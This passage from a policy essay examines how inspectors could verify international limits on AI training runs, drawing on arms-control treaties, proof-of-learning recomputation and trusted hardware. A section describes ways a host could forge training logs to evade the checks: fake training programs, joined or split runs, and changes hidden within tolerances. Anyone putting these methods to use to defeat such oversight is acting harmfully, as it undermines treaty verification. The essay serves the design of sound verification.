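| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices at entry | No personal electronics at the site (New START) | A machine that governments approved in advance (CWC) |
| Operating the computer | A host employee, at the inspectors' request (CWC) | The inspectors, on an offline computer the host supplies (American court protocols) |
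| Choosing what to see | The host may object, and the team leader must then insist in writing (CWC rule on questions) | The inspectors decide what is relevant (CWC rule on records) |
| Weights | Hash only, with the file closed, much as INF inspectors measured some canisters only from outside | The host's staff run tests the inspectors request (CWC rule on operating a plant) |
| Code | The host covers parts and shows in other ways that they are harmless (CWC managed access) | Inspectors read it on screen but may not copy it into notes (Anthropic court protocol) |
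| Log extracts | Signed prints of agreed entries, with copies for each side (New START photographs) | Copies of any relevant record, listed for the host (CWC) |
| Report | Facts only (INF) | Facts, plus inspectors' differing observations (CWC) |
| Classification | The host sets the level, with no time limit unless it chooses one (OPCW) | The level lapses unless the host defends it (adapted from American court rules) |

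A strict rule for model weights and a looser one for logs would probably work best. Inspectors lose very little under a strict rule on weights, but the same rule on logs could leave them with nothing to check.

### From the airport to the review room

At the point of entry, the inspectors hand over their phones, laptops, watches and anything else with memory or a radio. The devices go into a store with two locks, one for each side, like the INF equipment store. The inspectors keep paper notebooks, pens, simple calculators and two dice. New START is the better model here because even an approved laptop could copy a log. The inspectors can't run their own software on the records, so they depend more on what they can ask the host to run.

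At the site, the escort takes the inspectors to a review room with an offline computer that holds the company's records. A host employee types, and a second screen shows the inspectors every command. Letting the inspectors type, as American courts let reviewers do, would be riskier because inspectors have immunity.

The treaty's annex lists the kinds of query inspectors may make, such as "show the chips in use and operations completed for each hour" or "calculate the hash of checkpoint number __". Inspectors fill in the blanks on site by rolling dice. The host therefore knows in advance what kind of information it must show, but not which lines or files. Similarly, a New START host could not predict which loading tubes inspectors would pick.

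Before the first roll, the employee calculates a hash of the complete log, and the inspectors compare it with the hash the host deposited the day after the run ended. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that inspectors benefit if the host must commit to a record before learning how they will test it. If the inspectors want a query that is not on the list, the host can object. The team leader can then insist in writing, and any refusal goes into the report.

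### Reading the weights and the code

The weights never appear on the screen. The employee calculates the hashes of the first and last checkpoints and of ten others chosen by rolling dice, and the inspectors copy down the hashes. A treaty that also restricted what a model could do would need the looser option, because inspectors cannot learn anything about a model's abilities from a hash.

Inspectors have a better reason to read the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a host that submits a fake training program. The program overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the "training data" instead of learning them. If inspectors ran it, they would get exactly the checkpoints the host had declared.

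As a defence, Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the program has the structure of ordinary training:

*g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*f*(*X*ᵢ)), then *W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Here *W*ᵢ is the weights before step *i*, *X*ᵢ is the batch of data for that step, and *f* is the model. *L* measures the model's error, and the gradient *g*ᵢ shows how the error would change if each weight changed. The rule *u* turns the gradients into an adjustment to the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping *u* simple, for example under 10,000 characters of Python code, so that there is little room to hide anything in it.

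In the illustration, two of the six inspectors read the code on screen. They may write down file names, line numbers and answers to a list of agreed questions, such as "Does anything other than the update rule change the weights?" They may not copy the code. The host may cover passwords and access keys, but not the functions the questions are about.

### Printing the log and writing the report

For each log extract, the employee prints two copies showing the query, the time and the result. The inspectors compare the copies with the screen, and the team leader and the escort sign both. The copies include only the agreed columns, so machine names, user names and the error curve stay in the room.

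When the inspectors go through the hourly totals, they find that three hours are missing. Their report might record this as follows.

| Field | Sample report entry |
| --- | --- |
| Place and time | Review room, 11 June, 14:10 to 15:25 |
| Request | Chips in use and operations completed, for each hour of the declared run |
| Result | 1,437 hourly lines, each showing 20,000 chips. Total: 4.14 × 10²⁵ operations. Declared total: 4.15 × 10²⁵ |
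| Basis | Displayed by the host. Log matches the hash deposited on 2 May. Not recomputed |
| Ambiguity | No lines for 02:00 to 05:00 on 9 April. Escort stated that a power fault had stopped the run |
| Requested but not shown | Electricity records for 9 April. Escort stated that they also covered other customers |
| Not checked for lack of time | Code that loads the training data |
| Attachments | One signed print; list of 13 hashes |
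| Host's comment | The run resumed from the last checkpoint before the fault |
| Classification | OPCW Protected or equivalent, for two years |
| Signatures | Team leader; escort |

The entry contains no opinion on whether the company complied, but an analyst at home can use it to work out how much the gap matters. At full speed, 20,000 chips would have completed about 8.6 × 10²² operations in the three-hour gap, less than a thousandth of the limit, so the amount of missing computing is trivial. The gap would be more worrying if the host had joined the records of two different runs at that point.

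The "basis" line records whether a figure was only seen on the host's screen, came from a file that matched an earlier hash, or was confirmed by an independent calculation. Without it, a reader might give all three the same weight. The missile treaties' lists of required contents have no equivalent.

The expiry date should depend on how long each secret keeps its value. The figure for total computing might stay Protected for two years and notes on the code Highly Protected for ten, and the host could apply for longer. After the expiry date, the file should no longer be secret, but nobody should be allowed to destroy it, because a dispute might arise later. A separate rule would have to require the host to keep its checkpoints. If the host saved a 2-terabyte checkpoint every hour, the checkpoints from this run would fill about 2.9 petabytes.

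### Checking that the log is real

A New START inspector who signed a photograph could also see the missile itself, but the inspectors in the review room can see only a screen, which would look the same if the company had invented all 1,437 lines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Counting operations is easier than predicting harm, but inspectors still need something they can measure independently to do it.

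Much of the work on applying such checks to arms control starts from Shavit's proposal. The host keeps a *training transcript* of the settings, the training data in order and the checkpoints. The inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and have the training between them rerun. Shavit adapted this from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a paper on proving that someone had done the work of training a model.

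If the recorded checkpoints are *W*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ₊ₖ, and running *k* training steps from the first one produces *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, the segment passes if:

‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The distance between the recorded and recalculated weights must be smaller than a tolerance, ε. Without a tolerance, honest hosts would fail, because, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, even a correct computation may not match bit for bit when someone repeats it. Hashes of two slightly different results do not match, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes only to show that nobody has altered a record, and uses recomputation within a tolerance to show that the record is correct.

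In the illustration, the inspectors could re-run 30 of the hourly segments. If the host had faked a tenth of all segments, the inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one fake. But each segment originally ran for an hour on 20,000 chips, so a 1,000-chip machine of the same type would need 20 hours to re-run one and 25 days to re-run all 30. In a 72-hour visit it could finish only three, and the chance of catching the host would fall to 27 percent.

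Saving a checkpoint every six minutes would let the same machine re-run 30 segments in 60 hours, but the host would have to store about 29 petabytes. The treaty could instead let the machine keep running after the inspectors leave and have the inspectors add the results to the report later. That seems more practical, provided both sides can seal the machine.

### How a host could cheat the test

Shavit acknowledges that later researchers found ways to forge records that pass the original proof-of-learning test. Part of the difficulty is that *Proof-of-Learning* defines a dishonest forgery as one that takes less computing than the genuine training. A state hiding a banned model might be willing to use twice as much computing for the forgery as for the training.

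Some attacks do not even need much extra computing:

- **Joining two runs.** A host presents parts of two real runs as one. Every segment is genuine except the one containing the join. If the inspectors re-run 30 of about 1,440 segments at random, they have only a 2 percent chance of picking it. They should therefore also choose suspicious places, such as the segment that crosses the gap on 9 April.
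- **Splitting one run.** A host trains a model with 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but declares three runs of 8 × 10²⁵, each starting where the last one ended. All three are below the limit. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short recorded number. Developers often have good reasons to build on an earlier model, though, so a treaty might instead add up the operations for the whole series.
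- **Hiding behind the tolerance.** A host makes changes small enough to pass as ordinary hardware noise. New START's three percent tolerance on missile lengths created a similar opening.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) responds to some of these attacks with tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. One test relies on models' tendency to memorize the data they were just trained on. If the log lists a checkpoint straight after a certain batch, the model should do unusually well on that batch. Putting the data in a verifiably random order also makes it harder for a host to arrange a sequence that leads to the weights it wants.

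These tests have gaps too. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have tried them in only a few experiments, and the training data cannot be put in a random order when the model generates it during training, as in some reinforcement learning. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* also assumes that inspectors receive the whole transcript, which no host in an arms inspection would accept, and leaves confidential versions to future work.

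Some newer methods are designed for companies that pay someone else to train a model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) selects parts of a sealed record to re-run, and *OVIG* (2026) has an audit committee do the checking. The committee has an odd number of members, presumably to prevent ties, but two rival governments that disagreed about a re-run would have nobody to break the tie. OVIG also does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running figures that a training program uses to adjust the weights.

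Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared training took place. The company might have trained another model on the same chips during the spring and left it out of the log. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues would check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing the site did. Power meters could help, but a chip may use anything from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of its capacity, and there is no simple way to convert its electricity use into a number of operations. A host could also run a harmless job once, claim to have run it ten times, and use the spare time to train the secret model.

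### Trusted hardware and jointly built machines

Inspectors could get records from the chips themselves instead of trusting the company's log. In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, at random times, and records the copy's hash. Inspectors later visit a sample of the chips, read the hashes, and ask the host for transcripts that explain them.

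Inspectors might not need to examine many chips. Shavit calculates that if the owner has 100,000 chips and the threshold is 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a banned run within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip saves a copy about once every ten days. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, so to enforce the threshold itself, inspectors would have to use half of it in the formula and inspect more chips.

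The weakness is that the host has the chips all year. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, although this usually leaves damage that inspectors could find. It would be more serious if a government had persuaded the chipmaker to build in a secret way around the logging, because a sample of undamaged chips would not reveal it. Baker and colleagues also expect hackers could break current versions of *Confidential Computing*, a chip feature that lets a program work on data without showing it to the machine's owner.

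Protected hardware can also be slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a protected part of a processor to recheck secretly selected training steps, but frequent checks would hold up the training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) tries to reduce this delay by making the proof depend on hashing steps that take little compute instead of the whole training program, but its verifier needs access to the model's complete starting state. That might be acceptable for a model that starts from random numbers, but not for one that builds on a secret predecessor.

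Both governments could instead agree on a separate machine for the checks, which Shavit calls a *trusted cluster*. It has no outside connection, and both sides are satisfied that it is safe. The host loads its transcript, and the machine confirms that the files match the hashes the host reported earlier, then re-runs the chosen segments. Baker and colleagues describe the same principle, in which a lot of information can go in but only a little, such as "pass" or "fail", can come out.

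This would suit the illustrated inspection well. The team could change "not recomputed" in the report to "recomputed, 30 segments, all within tolerance" without seeing any weights or data. But Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done. A cluster would need chips that could reproduce the company's calculations closely enough, and the inspectors might not trust those chips if a company in the host state had designed them.

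New START's requirement for commercially available cameras suggests a partial answer. The two governments could buy 20 identical servers and let the inspectors choose at random which ones to use and which to take home and dismantle. The servers they used would have to stay behind, since they would have held the company's data. Dismantling the others would expose a fault that the host had added to some of the servers, but perhaps not one that the chipmaker had put in all of them.

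### What treaty proposals say about inspectors' records

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI that surpasses humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the illustration. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

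The draft is fairly strict about confidentiality. States must report all the code and data for such a run to a technical body, whose staff may examine them only under supervision. The system must log their access and protect the material against copying. Inspectors "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility".

The articles on training, chip monitoring and challenge inspections have no rules on handwritten notes, inspectors' photographs or the form of an inspection report. The draft leaves several monitoring details to annexes, which could fill these gaps. Until they do, the ban on removing data could be read to cover even the number 20,000 in a notebook. A list of figures that inspectors may take away would solve this.

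The draft also contradicts itself on who receives information. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors may give the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) only what is pertinent to the agreement. Yet the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to both countries unfiltered. The technical body can also ask for checkpoints, so on a literal reading China could receive the weights of an American model. Another article prevents states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. That article is presumably meant to prevail, but the draft should make that explicit.

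Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification instead of a treaty text:

- security features in chips;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. The technical layers protect secrets mainly by limiting what leaves the machines, so inspectors would have less need to write down anything sensitive.

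They also describe a simpler arrangement for interviews. The host puts its declarations, such as training code, on a personal computer. An employee reads the parts about their own work and can say whether those parts are true, while representatives of both sides watch from where they can't see the screen. The inspectors may take away only a hash, to check that the host has made the same claims elsewhere. An employee who helped to write a log is better placed than any inspector to notice that someone has changed it, but might be too loyal or frightened to speak up.

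*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers several possible agreements and how to verify them. A summary from its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says verification should ideally show that a state is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Inspectors have secrets too, including what their government already suspects. A follow-up article, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), argues that new tools could make it possible to verify compliance without states or companies exposing their secrets.

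Other proposals raise new recording problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international warrants to search buildings, files and computers, perhaps with the approval of an international judge whom the host has accepted. Such a warrant would need to specify what the searchers could copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours of data centres in which a remote auditor directs what the camera shows. This resembles the host-operated camera, except that the pictures leave the site before the host can check what is in the background.

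*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as already deployable, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks designed to catch active deception. The framework's designers considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", so the first AI inspectors would probably rely heavily on screens, prints and notebooks.

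### Should inspectors keep private notebooks?

A host could reasonably object that inviolable notebooks are too dangerous at an AI site, because a single page could hold a very valuable training method.

The treaty could keep inspectors' notes protected but split them between two notebooks, one for logs and one for code. Inspectors would never have the log notebook with them while code was on the screen, and they would take it home after the inspection. The code notebook would stay at the site in a safe with two locks, so the host could not read it and the inspectors could not remove it. The next inspection team could consult it. This combines the INF equipment store with the OPCW's practice of leaving some documents locked up at a plant.

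Analysts at home could not study the code notes. The safe also would not stop an inspector from memorising a short algorithm and writing it down at the hotel. The host could reduce this risk by showing each inspector only part of the code. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an AI model could examine code. The model could run inside a machine that released only a small result, so no inspector would need to read the code. However, METR's researchers found several errors when they used an AI model to analyse records at OpenAI, so both sides would want to test the model first.

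The host might still ask to read the log notebook before it left the site. Reading it would show the host which figures the inspectors doubted and how they had searched for mistakes. A dishonest host could also label an awkward finding a trade secret and cross it out. The inspectors would then probably write down as little as possible, which would make their report worse.

If both sides trusted an official from a third country, that official could read the notebook instead. The official would check only whether a page contained code or other banned material, and could seal a disputed page but not destroy it. The inspection report would record that a page had been sealed and what the page was about. The treaty's joint commission would then decide whether to release the page.

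A third-country reader would need to recognise a valuable method, and might steal it. The commission might also fail to agree, in which case a host could withhold a finding by disputing the page it appears on. The treaty should therefore set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and say what happens if the commission has not decided by then. In that case, pages of log figures could go to the inspectors' government, while pages of code stayed sealed at the site.
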